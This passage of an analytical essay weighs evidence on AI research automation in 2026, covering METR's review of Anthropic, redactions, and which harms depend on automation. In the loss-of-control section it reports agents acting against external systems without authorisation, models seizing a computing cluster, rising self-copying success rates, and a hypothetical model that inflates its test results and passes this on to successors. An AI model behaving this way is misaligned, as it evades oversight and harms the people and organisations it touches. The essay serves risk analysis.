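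The trial was unusually good evidence because random assignment kept the developers from reserving AI for the tasks that suited it best. However, the tools it tested are now old. Some developers also had little experience with AI, which Kwa thinks partly explains their mistake but is not a problem at Anthropic. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the trial about how much the models of late 2026 speed up research.

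The trial is still a useful warning about self-reports, because its developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of nearly 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, a reported 4x gain would really be about 2.7x, and a reported 12x gain about 8x. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size, and it could be much larger for people who now hand over most of their coding. But an error of the trial's size would not turn today's reported gains into a loss.

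Kwa explains that METR could not run a new trial to measure AI's effect because AI had become so useful that developers preferred not to work without it. Recruiting only willing developers would not solve the problem, because they might still withhold the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose AI halves the time needed for six tasks out of ten and makes no difference to the other four. If developers offer only those four for the trial, it will show no benefit. This bias could grow as AI becomes more useful.

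One alternative is to give everyone AI but vary its quality, since people are more likely to accept a weaker model than none. In a pilot described by METR, participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. This design measures how much research gains from a *better* model, and that gain determines whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. It doesn't measure the total effect of AI, and a task with a clear score again leaves out most research taste.

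### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's earlier statements show why access to internal data matters. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the report's evidence inadequate. A staff survey was too small and too crude to provide much evidence about the risk, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating all of it.

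METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed only because of other evidence that appeared after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests of the model. The model was probably safe in this respect, but an outsider could not have known that from Anthropic's case.

A similar difficulty arose in August, when Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that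 "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but did not show how close that estimate was to two.

The distinction mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a large enough acceleration as an early warning. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

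Outsiders also can't see all the evidence behind METR's own report, though the problem is less severe. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public from the full assessment of about 100 pages. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it, and it could publish its main conclusions freely. METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another team with the same data might therefore have reached a different estimate.

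Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

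This is a good reason to keep some technical details from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep them from everyone else, since a government or a second team of evaluators could read the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report. Anthropic also has commercial interests here. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that when METR published its findings, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors may like evidence of rapid progress, while regulators may see it as a reason to intervene, so it is hard to say which way the company would want to mislead people.

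McCandlish promised a further report within weeks, with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and where it stands under its safety policy. The report could clarify the company's reasoning, but it would not be an independent check. Outsiders can already recalculate the trend in public models, and they can test Anthropic's unreleased models if the company releases them. If those models score well above the old trend on benchmarks Anthropic did not choose, the scores would support METR's finding of an acceleration. Those scores would not show how much of the acceleration came from AI, because that evidence is in the company's records of its staff, experiments and compute.

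## Which harms depend on substantial automation

Faster progress at an AI company does not by itself harm anyone, so the argument needs a third step, which is that faster progress and weaker human oversight lead to serious harm. The Institute for Progress names three harms that could follow: capabilities that favour attackers, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. It calls all three plausible "assuming accelerated progress", but some depend on that assumption much more than others. Attackers already use AI, and AI agents have broken into outside systems, while companies still depend on people for their research.

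### Dangerous capabilities before defences

Automation could lead to these harms by producing dangerous capabilities before anyone has built defences against them. Suppose that, at today's rate of progress, AI will be able to break into one type of hospital computer in four years, and hospitals need three years to replace those computers, so they finish a year early. If AI progress doubles in speed, AI will be able to break in after two years, leaving the hospitals vulnerable for a year.

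AI also helps defenders, so the outcome depends on both speeds. Let T be the time until the dangerous capability arrives at today's pace, and D the time the defence takes at today's pace. If AI progress becomes *a* times as fast and defensive work *b* times as fast, then:

period of exposure = D/b − T/a

In the hospital example, T is 4 and D is 3. If both speeds double, the result is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 years, so the hospitals still finish in time. They are late only if *a* is more than 4/3 times *b*.

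Some defensive work is hard to speed up. A model that finds a flaw in hospital software can often write the fix too, but staff still have to install it without interrupting care. Vaccines need clinical trials and factories. In such cases *b* may stay close to 1 while *a* grows.

Under the formula, defenders can also be late without any acceleration. If hospitals needed five years to replace their computers, they would be a year late at today's pace and three years late if AI progress doubled in speed. The Institute for Progress calls a field "offense-dominant" when defenders cannot develop or deploy defences in time. By that definition, some fields may already be offense-dominant, and acceleration would add others.

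Claude Mythos significantly raised the cybersecurity abilities of the best models in one release. In the Institute's most worrying scenarios, jumps of that size or larger come every week or even every day. If a large organisation takes a month to test and install a security update, weekly jumps would expose it to about four new sets of threats before it had dealt with the first. But if jumps of this size now come about once a year, weekly jumps would require progress roughly 50 times as fast, whereas METR's central estimate for Anthropic is a doubling of speed.

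### Research that people no longer check

Automation can also cause harm by reducing how much of the research people understand and check, even if progress does not speed up. This problem may begin well before full automation, according to *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a warning about automated research that the UK government published on 30 November. The letter is from the directors of the institute, which tests advanced models for the government.

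According to Inc. Russia's (2026) summary of the letter, even partial automation is dangerous if AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check. Companies then have to rely on other AI systems to do the checking, and any errors those systems miss can affect the next generation of models.

According to OpenAI figures in the same summary, the company's average researcher manages agent work equivalent to almost six eight-hour days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. A researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day checking this work would have had about two hours for each hour of agent work at the start of the year, but would now have only about ten minutes.

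Ten minutes may be plenty if a computer can test the result, for example by measuring whether a program runs faster. It is much less likely to be enough for an experiment whose result has several possible explanations. However, the figures don't show how much of the agents' work needs careful checking, since researchers may throw a lot of it away.

AI reviewers can make up for some of the missing human attention, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to a company's training code each week, ten of which contain a serious flaw. An AI reviewer that catches 90% of flaws lets one through each week. Adding a second reviewer that is equally good, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, reduces that to one every ten weeks. But a copy of the first reviewer will probably miss the same flaw.

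A company would have to re-examine a random sample of the work it had already approved and count the mistakes to find out whether more serious errors are getting through, because a growing workload does not prove that they are. AISI's directors acknowledge that they do not know when or by how much AI development will speed up, and that shortages of compute and data, or AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress. Many of their statistics come from the developers' own assessments.

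In their letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also warn more broadly about safety techniques, writing that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". This lack of evidence is a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence that the techniques will fail.

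### Capabilities that favour attackers

The evidence that AI helps attackers is strongest for cyberattacks. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest cyberattack test. The test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that produces commercially sensitive research. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had spent five months preparing the test, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

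AISI regards this as a minimum estimate of what the two models can do. But the simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. A real attacker would usually face both obstacles. However, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that by December 2025 AISI had found ways around the safeguards in every system it tested, although this was getting harder.

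AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. It first found that this length doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over two years, the length would grow eightfold with a doubling time of eight months and 28-fold with one of five months. AISI calls its set of tasks narrow, so the trend may not apply to every kind of attack.

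Real attacks also provide evidence. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. One attack that month forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Burnham said that AI tools had enabled it, but the authorities had not yet determined who was responsible, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

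These reports show that misuse is already a practical problem, but they are a poor measure of how much AI adds to it. Some of the increase could come from organisations getting better at recognising AI-assisted attacks or more willing to report them. An attack that used AI might also have succeeded without it.

The evidence is more mixed for biological attacks. The Institute for Progress cites research in which current models designed functional viral genomes, but an attacker would still need someone who can carry out the laboratory work. A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps novices with such work. Some of the roughly 150 participants had access to language models, and others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

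With groups of this size, the difference amounts to about one person, so the trial does not show that AI made novices worse. It doesn't rule out a large benefit either, because so few participants succeeded that the result is statistically compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI nearly tripling it. The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial cannot show what novices could do with the much better models of late 2026.

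AISI had published more worrying findings in December 2025. Non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus than when using only the internet, Transformer reports. AISI also said that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a person can write a workable plan and still fail to carry it out. The trial is better evidence on whether AI helps an untrained person finish the practical work, since it compared randomly assigned groups on that outcome. AISI's findings are better evidence that AI is removing obstacles to planning. Help with planning may matter most for people who already have laboratory training, and a trial of novices is a poor guide to how much AI would help them.

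None of this evidence depends on full automation of AI research. Attackers can misuse models that people designed, and such models would keep improving for some time even if automation went no further. More automation could still make misuse considerably worse by giving defenders less time.

### Loss of control

In several incidents in 2026, companies' AI agents reached external systems without authorisation. The Institute for Progress cites these incidents as evidence that developers already struggle to control new models. The most serious one it describes is the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI) later reported similar but less complex incidents. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 attempts at a single cybersecurity challenge.

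This is a rate of about 8%, but the same rate shouldn't be expected in ordinary use, because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. All the attempts also involved the same challenge, and another might have led to many more incidents or none. Even so, the repeated behaviour makes it harder to dismiss the Hugging Face breach as a freak accident.

AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, so people lost control of the agents only temporarily. For the loss to be irreversible, AI systems would have to keep operating despite determined efforts to stop them. To do that, they would probably need to obtain their own computers and keep access to them.

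AISI has tested some of the necessary skills. In controlled tests of whether models can copy themselves to other computers, success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer. In December 2025, AISI thought models were still unlikely to succeed in the real world, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computing resources. It had also seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

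That assessment is now a year old. In July 2026 OpenAI's models took over one of the company's own computing clusters, which suggests that gaining access has become less of an obstacle. A House of Lords Library briefing written before the July incidents reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, this would change. The incidents make the experts' shared view look less secure, but they do not show that a model could survive a serious attempt to shut it down.

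Automated research adds a danger that none of these incidents involved. Suppose a model has learned to make its test results look better than they are. People designing the next model and its tests would have a fair chance of noticing, but if the flawed model does this work itself, it may pass the tendency on to its successor and write tests that miss it. The Institute for Progress warns that the situation could get worse if a company put a model with harmful tendencies in full charge of developing more advanced ones. The incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, so they provide little evidence on how likely this danger is.

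Acceleration would make such a problem harder to stop. Suppose a company needs three months to investigate a suspicious result. If it trains a new model every six months, it can finish the investigation before the next one, but if it trains one every month, it will have trained three more by the time it finishes. It could pause training while it investigates, but competitors could then get ahead.

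### Concentration of power

The third harm has the least direct evidence. The Institute for Progress worries that a company could automate its research, keep the best models for itself and move far ahead of everyone else. The company might then dominate parts of the economy, or gain a large advantage in cyber operations or persuasion.

The first part of this scenario is already happening to some extent. According to Inc. Russia, companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. The faster progress gets, the more this delay matters. If a measure of capability doubles every four months, a company with a six-month lead over the public has models that score about 2.8 times as high. If it doubles every month, the company's models score 64 times as high.

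A large lead in capability would not automatically give a company power over others. Companies have a strong incentive to release their models because they make money by selling access to them. Competitors also limit what one company can do. AISI found in 2025 that the gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, had narrowed considerably. But faster AI progress could widen such gaps again, because a competitor that stayed three months behind would fall further behind in capability.

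Full automation could also concentrate power even if it didn't speed up AI progress. A company that depends on hundreds of researchers can't easily use its models for something most of those researchers oppose, because they can refuse, resign or alert the public. If AI did all the research, the company's leaders would need far fewer people to cooperate.

The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has observed it in an AI company. The Institute for Progress calls the risks of power concentration speculative and points to past cases of companies using power imbalances to cause widespread harm. These cases are good evidence that a company might abuse a large advantage, but much weaker evidence on whether automated research would create one.

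### Would skill at AI research carry over to other fields?

These harms require AI to be good at tasks other than improving AI. The Institute for Progress notes that gains on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not transfer to messy tasks in the real world. If they don't, even very fast progress in AI research might have only modest effects elsewhere.

Cybersecurity requires the least transfer of skills from AI research, because both involve writing code, running experiments on computers and finding out quickly whether something works. During the Zero Energy test, OpenAI's models carried out original security research on their own, which AISI had not seen before. This suggests that general skill with software is useful for attacks, although OpenAI may also have trained the models specifically on security tasks.

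Sceptics doubt that the skill will spread much further, partly because today's models have poor *sample efficiency*: they need a great many examples to learn something. Language models train on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. If a model needs a million examples to learn a task and a field has only 10,000, getting better at coding doesn't provide the missing examples.

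One reply is that automated research could solve this problem directly. A training method 100 times more sample-efficient would make 10,000 examples enough. Researchers can test such methods entirely on a computer, by hiding most of an existing dataset and measuring how well a model learns from the rest. AI agents do best on tasks with a clear target like this. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that such a method exists and that agents could find it.

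A second objection is that many fields depend on trial and error in the physical world. Suppose developing a new material takes 20 rounds of experiments at three weeks each, or 60 weeks in total. An AI system that chose its experiments twice as well might need only 10 rounds, or 30 weeks. A system that thought a thousand times faster but chose no better would still need almost 60 weeks, because it would spend nearly all of that time waiting for results.

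People who expect more transfer reply that AI could run many experiments at once and replace others with simulations. Both would help, but running experiments in parallel is less useful when each one depends on the result of the last, and simulations are reliable only if someone has checked them against real experiments. Physical limits may also slow defenders more than attackers. Vaccine developers have to show that a vaccine is safe enough to give to millions of people, a step that attackers can skip.

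The remaining objection is that data specific to each field is often hard to obtain. Hospital records are confidential, manufacturers keep their production data secret, and skilled workers may never write down much of what they know. Even AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, relied on a public database that scientists had built over decades, and most fields have no comparable database.

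AI companies could buy some of this data or collect it as people use their models. This reply is convincing for office work, where customers already give models their documents and correct the results. It's less convincing for laboratories and factories, where someone may first have to install sensors or run new experiments.

These doubts about transfer weaken some fears much more than others. Dominating a large part of the economy would require AI to be good at many different kinds of work, and a biological attack would require practical skills that AI research does not teach. Someone who expects little transfer therefore has good reason to worry less about both. They have much less reason to relax about cyberattacks or agents that escape control, because the skills involved are close to those of AI research.

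### How the harms change with the degree of automation

We consider which harms remain plausible in four cases. With no further automation, AI's share of the research stays where it is, though models keep improving as companies add chips and people find new methods. With partial automation, AI does most of the research while people direct and check it, and progress may be two or three times as fast as before. The other two cases assume full automation. In one, progress stays on its present trend, perhaps because chips are scarce, and in the other it becomes much faster.

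| Harm | No further automation | Partial automation | Full automation without acceleration | Full automation with acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by attackers | Plausible: attackers already use AI | Plausible: defenders may have less time | Plausible: the threat grows at today's pace | Plausible and worse: defences fall far behind |
| Temporary loss of control | Plausible: it happened in 2026 | Plausible: people check a smaller share of the work | Plausible: AI does most of the checking | Plausible and worse: people also have less time to react |
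| Irreversible loss of control | Weak case: people still run the research | Some support: missed flaws can reach later models | Plausible: models design their successors, but people have time to notice problems | Most plausible: people have little time to notice problems |
| Concentration of power | Weak case: companies need their staff and face close competitors | Some support: internal models may pull ahead | Plausible: leaders need few people to cooperate | Most plausible: the lead in capability also grows quickly |
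| A rapid series of jumps beyond all preparation | Very weak case: single jumps occur, but not every week | Weak case: progress would have to be far faster | Excluded, because progress stays on trend | Plausible if the acceleration is very large |

The entries for misuse and temporary loss of control are based on real events, while most of the others are based on arguments about mechanisms. So "plausible" is much better supported in the top two rows than in the bottom three.

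Public debate concentrates on an intelligence explosion, so people can easily overlook the case where AI research is fully automated but progress does not speed up. A government that watched only the speed of progress would not notice that AI was designing and checking its own successors, or that a company could run its research with very few people.

Some invented numbers show how much the total risk can depend on the most extreme case. Suppose someone gives the four cases probabilities of 20%, 50%, 10% and 20%, in the order of the table. They put the chance of a very damaging AI-assisted cyberattack at 20% with no further automation, 25% with partial automation, 25% with full automation but no acceleration, and 40% with full automation and acceleration. For an irreversible loss of control, they give 0.05%, 0.2%, 1% and 5%. They calculate the overall probability of each harm by multiplying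 its chance in each case by the probability of that case and adding the results.

| Harm | Overall probability | Share from full automation with acceleration | Overall probability if that case is impossible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Very damaging cyberattack | 27% | 30% | 24% |
| Irreversible loss of control | 1.2% | 83% | 0.25% |

The last column reassigns the 20% from full automation with acceleration to partial automation. This person would then be almost as worried about cyberattacks as before, but their estimate for irreversible loss of control would fall by about four-fifths. Other numbers would change the size of these effects, but the contrast would remain as long as acceleration multiplies the chance of losing control by much more than it multiplies the chance of a cyberattack.

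The Institute's condition of accelerated progress is therefore too strict for misuse and temporary loss of control, which are plausible with today's level of automation. The case for irreversible loss of control and extreme concentration of power depends heavily on substantial automation, and acceleration makes it considerably stronger. Only the rapid series of jumps requires acceleration by definition, and that acceleration would have to be far greater than any METR found at Anthropic.

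## Whether new evidence could settle the dispute in advance

The worst harms depend heavily on whether AI takes over AI research and whether progress then accelerates, so governments would like to know both in advance. Researchers could collect far more evidence than they have now, but one of the main findings of the July 2025 CSET workshop was that the two sides of the debate may still disagree even with more evidence.

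Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong views tended to fall into two groups. One group expected rapid progress towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in every field. The other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still worse than people in some important areas. Both groups' assumptions let them explain why a contrary result would be temporary.

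### Explaining away contrary results

At the time of the workshop, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expect a plateau can take this as a sign that models lack general intelligence. People who expect fast progress can reply that the models only lack good software for controlling a computer, and that performance will catch up quickly once somebody writes it.

The rising share of research tasks that AI can do is open to the same kind of dispute. People who expect fast progress argue that each newly automated task speeds up the work of automating the rest. People who expect a plateau reply that AI has taken over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check. If so, rapid progress on those tasks only means companies will reach the hard ones sooner.

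Both replies are reasonable, and researchers can partly test them. If poor software was the obstacle, an old model should do much better with new software and no further training. If AI has taken over only the easy tasks, its success rate should drop sharply as tasks get vaguer. But neither reply has a deadline, so a person whose prediction fails can move it to the following year.

Failing to observe a bottleneck is just as ambiguous because, as Toner and colleagues point out, the bottleneck may not exist or may not have started to matter yet. METR found no strong evidence of bottlenecks at Anthropic, but it looked only 12 months ahead.

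### How far an observation can move a belief

Suppose that within six months, models can complete tasks twice as long as today. With invented numbers, say this has a probability of 0.9 if an intelligence explosion is coming and 0.75 if progress will eventually level off. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2. To update a belief, we multiply the odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

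Someone who gave the explosion a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, now has odds of 1.2 to 1, which is about 55%. Ten independent observations of this strength would multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and raise the probability to 86%. The table includes a much more decisive observation, whose probability of appearing is 0.5 before an explosion and 0.02 before a plateau.

| Initial belief in an explosion | After one weak observation (ratio 1.2) | After ten independent ones | After one decisive observation (ratio 25) |
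|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 2.4% | 11% | 34% |
| 50% | 55% | 86% | 96% |
| 90% | 92% | 98% | 99.6% |

After ten weak observations, the sceptic in the first row and the believer in the last row would still be far apart. Real indicators are also rarely independent. When a company trains a model to be better at coding, its benchmark scores, the length of tasks it can do and the share of code it writes may all rise together. If ten indicators follow a single trend, then once the first is observed, the other nine are almost certain whichever view is right, and someone who starts at 50% ends near 55%.

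A halt in the trend would be more informative. On the same numbers, the chance of not seeing longer tasks is 0.1 if an explosion is coming and 0.25 if a plateau is. The ratio is 0.4, so a 50% belief in an explosion would fall to 29%. When both sides expect an indicator to rise, its failure to rise is therefore stronger evidence against an explosion than its rise would be for one.

So far, both people have agreed on how likely the evidence is under each outcome and differed only in their initial beliefs. In practice, people often disagree about these likelihoods too. Suppose both think there is a 90% chance of seeing the share of automated tasks rise before an explosion. One thinks the chance of seeing this before a plateau is 30%, while the other, who expects AI to take over the easy tasks either way, puts it at 85%. If both start out thinking an explosion is 50% likely, seeing the rise moves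 the first to 75% and the second only to 51%, so the evidence creates a disagreement they didn't have before.

### Which indicators would help

A useful indicator should change early, differ depending on which side is right, and be visible to outsiders. Toner and colleagues expect capability tests to give early warning, because a model can usually do a task before companies rely on it for that task. Signs from inside the companies tend to come later, but they reflect real work. The third column below is a judgement based on each side's assumptions.

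| Indicator | Timing | Do the two sides predict different values? | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of well-defined tasks | Early | Hardly, unless the trend bends | Outside testers and companies |
| Performance on messy tasks | Early | Yes | Mostly companies |
| Learning on the job | Early | Yes | Anyone could test it, but good measures are scarce |
| Coding and experiment benchmarks | Early | Hardly, because both expect high scores | Outside testers and companies |
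| Tests of research ideas and strategy | Early, but perhaps only just | Yes | Mostly companies |
| Spending on AI-designed experiments | Late | Yes | Companies |
| Hiring of researchers | Late | Yes | Companies, and partly the public |
| Size of delegated tasks | Late | Only if AI also chooses the direction | Companies |
| Gap between internal and public models | Late | Somewhat | Companies |

Task length is the easiest of these to follow, but forecasters disagree about how to interpret it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what length would show that AI can replace human programmers, or whether any finite length would. The three work at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence. In April, Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement from tasks that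 take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lowering the requirement makes the forecast date earlier even if the measured trend stays the same.

Performance on messy tasks would distinguish the two views better. People who expect fast progress think models will soon perform nearly as well on vague, collaborative work as on clean tests, while people who expect a plateau think a large gap will remain. Learning on the job is also a good indicator because current models cannot build up skills over months as a new employee does. If they could do this from few examples, that would weaken a main reason to expect a plateau and a main reason to doubt that skill at AI research will transfer to other fields.

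Spending may show what a company really thinks of its models' judgement. A company that devotes most of its chips for experiments to those designed by AI is risking money on AI's research taste. Hiring gives a similar signal, for instance if a company dismissed junior engineers and recruited senior scientists. But if automation moved fast, AI could take over the staff's work before the company changed its hiring. It would also help to know which tasks people do now that they did not do a year ago, since a steady supply of new human tasks would support the "expanding pie" picture.

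The gap between internal and public models cannot settle the dispute because it has too many possible explanations. A company may hold back a model to gain an advantage in research, or because the model is expensive to run or unsafe to release.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, many of which require company records. The metrics include how researchers spend their time, the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour, and trials that compare people's performance with AI's. Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is reliable, but several together can make up for each other's weaknesses. This works best when the metrics fail for different reasons. Staff surveys and a company's own ratings of its AI could both be too high because everyone at the company is enthusiastic, whereas spending records would not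 share that error.

Outsiders can estimate headcount and compute use from public sources, but little else. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments it directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. Data on the last of these would bear most directly on research taste.

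### Who changed their minds in 2026

METR's November report is the best test so far of whether evidence can change people's minds. The AI Futures Project had barely changed its forecasts in August, when the most aggressive of its model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. METR's central estimates imply a speedup of almost exactly 1.7 times.

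Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within a week in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They define the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" as roughly the point where a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, all the forecasters in the group thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

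Several of the group's methods give dates in 2027 or 2028, but they are not independent. One extends Anthropic's recent rate of progress in a straight line, another extends the company's own ratings of automation, and a third extends its employees' reports of their productivity. All three therefore depend heavily on one company. When the group adjusted its main model to fit METR's result, the median date moved later, to February 2027, and it moved later still when they also required the model to fit a speed-up of only 1.2x in May. This sensitivity to one extra data point is a reason to distrust the exact dates. The group also could not confidently explain why its earlier model had been wrong.

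Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. According to Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and thinks superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. His colleague Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

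Zvi Mowshowitz changed his view only slightly, because he had already believed the companies' claims about their own speed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He notes that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when AI reaches a given milestone.

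The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced. But two weeks later, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. His main point is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, whereas people who expect a plateau mostly doubt the next step, from automated AI research to AI that can do everything else. METR's report is therefore no reason to give up the view that a lack of data from other fields will stop AI short of superintelligence.

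This objection is convincing. METR's result is strong evidence against the view that AI would add little speed in 2026, which Greenblatt and others who worried about an explosion had also held. It is much weaker evidence about whether progress will level off later, because either a temporary growth spurt or the start of an explosion could have doubled the speed in 2026.

Tadepalli also questions how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. He calculates that doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would alone have made progress about 1.24 times as fast. If METR's estimate of 1.9x is right, that leaves a speed-up of about 1.5x unexplained. He also argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more chips. In that case, AI would still be an indirect cause of the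 extra progress.

His argument about productivity is harder to answer. In the model he uses, a sevenfold gain from AI would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, and he doubts that its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, which implies a gain of only about 1.3x. However, OpenAI asked them to compare the best current AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, so the answer leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 had already contributed. The total gain from AI should be larger.

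The philosopher Toby Ord reads Anthropic's scores differently. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4x. Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main reason that Anthropic did not redact. That may be true, but it gives outside sceptics little reason to change their minds. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is far more alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

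Another sceptic, Naam, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work at OpenAI and Google is much messier than METR's test tasks, and that AI can handle only much shorter pieces of it. The length of real tasks at OpenAI that AI could do with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

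Naam and METR could both be right, since they studied different companies and different kinds of work. That would leave the problem that Toner and colleagues described. People who expect fast progress can say that messy work lags but will catch up, and people who expect a plateau can say that they predicted the lag. Four months of OpenAI data are too little to decide between them, but two years of the same data might be enough.

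Tadepalli suspects that people are changing their minds asymmetrically. As counterevidence, he points out that Google DeepMind's newest models have caught up in public tests, although its research automation looks closer to OpenAI's than to the acceleration METR described at Anthropic. He argues that catching up should have been difficult if better internal AI decided who was ahead. The likelihood ratios are a reason to take his complaint seriously. In the earlier example, a person at 50% has an 82.5% chance of moving to 55% and a 17.5% chance of moving to 29%, so their expected estimate is still 50%. Anyone who would have raised their estimate after a finding of 2x should therefore have been ready to lower it after a finding of 1.1x.

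### What the two sides already agree on

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tested whether experts could find evidence that would settle such disputes. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together 22 people. The median participant in the worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most.

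Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. They were much closer on whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI might become dangerous. The study was small and took place before AI did much of the work at AI companies, but it supports the workshop's finding that near-term evidence has limited power to bring the two sides together.

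A joint statement published in November 2025 also set out common ground between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that expects AI to change society gradually. The statement grew out of discussions at the CSET workshop. Both sides expected AI to reach the maximum score on most existing benchmarks soon. If both views predict high scores, further ones on those benchmarks have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind. The two sides also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

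### Evidence that comes too late

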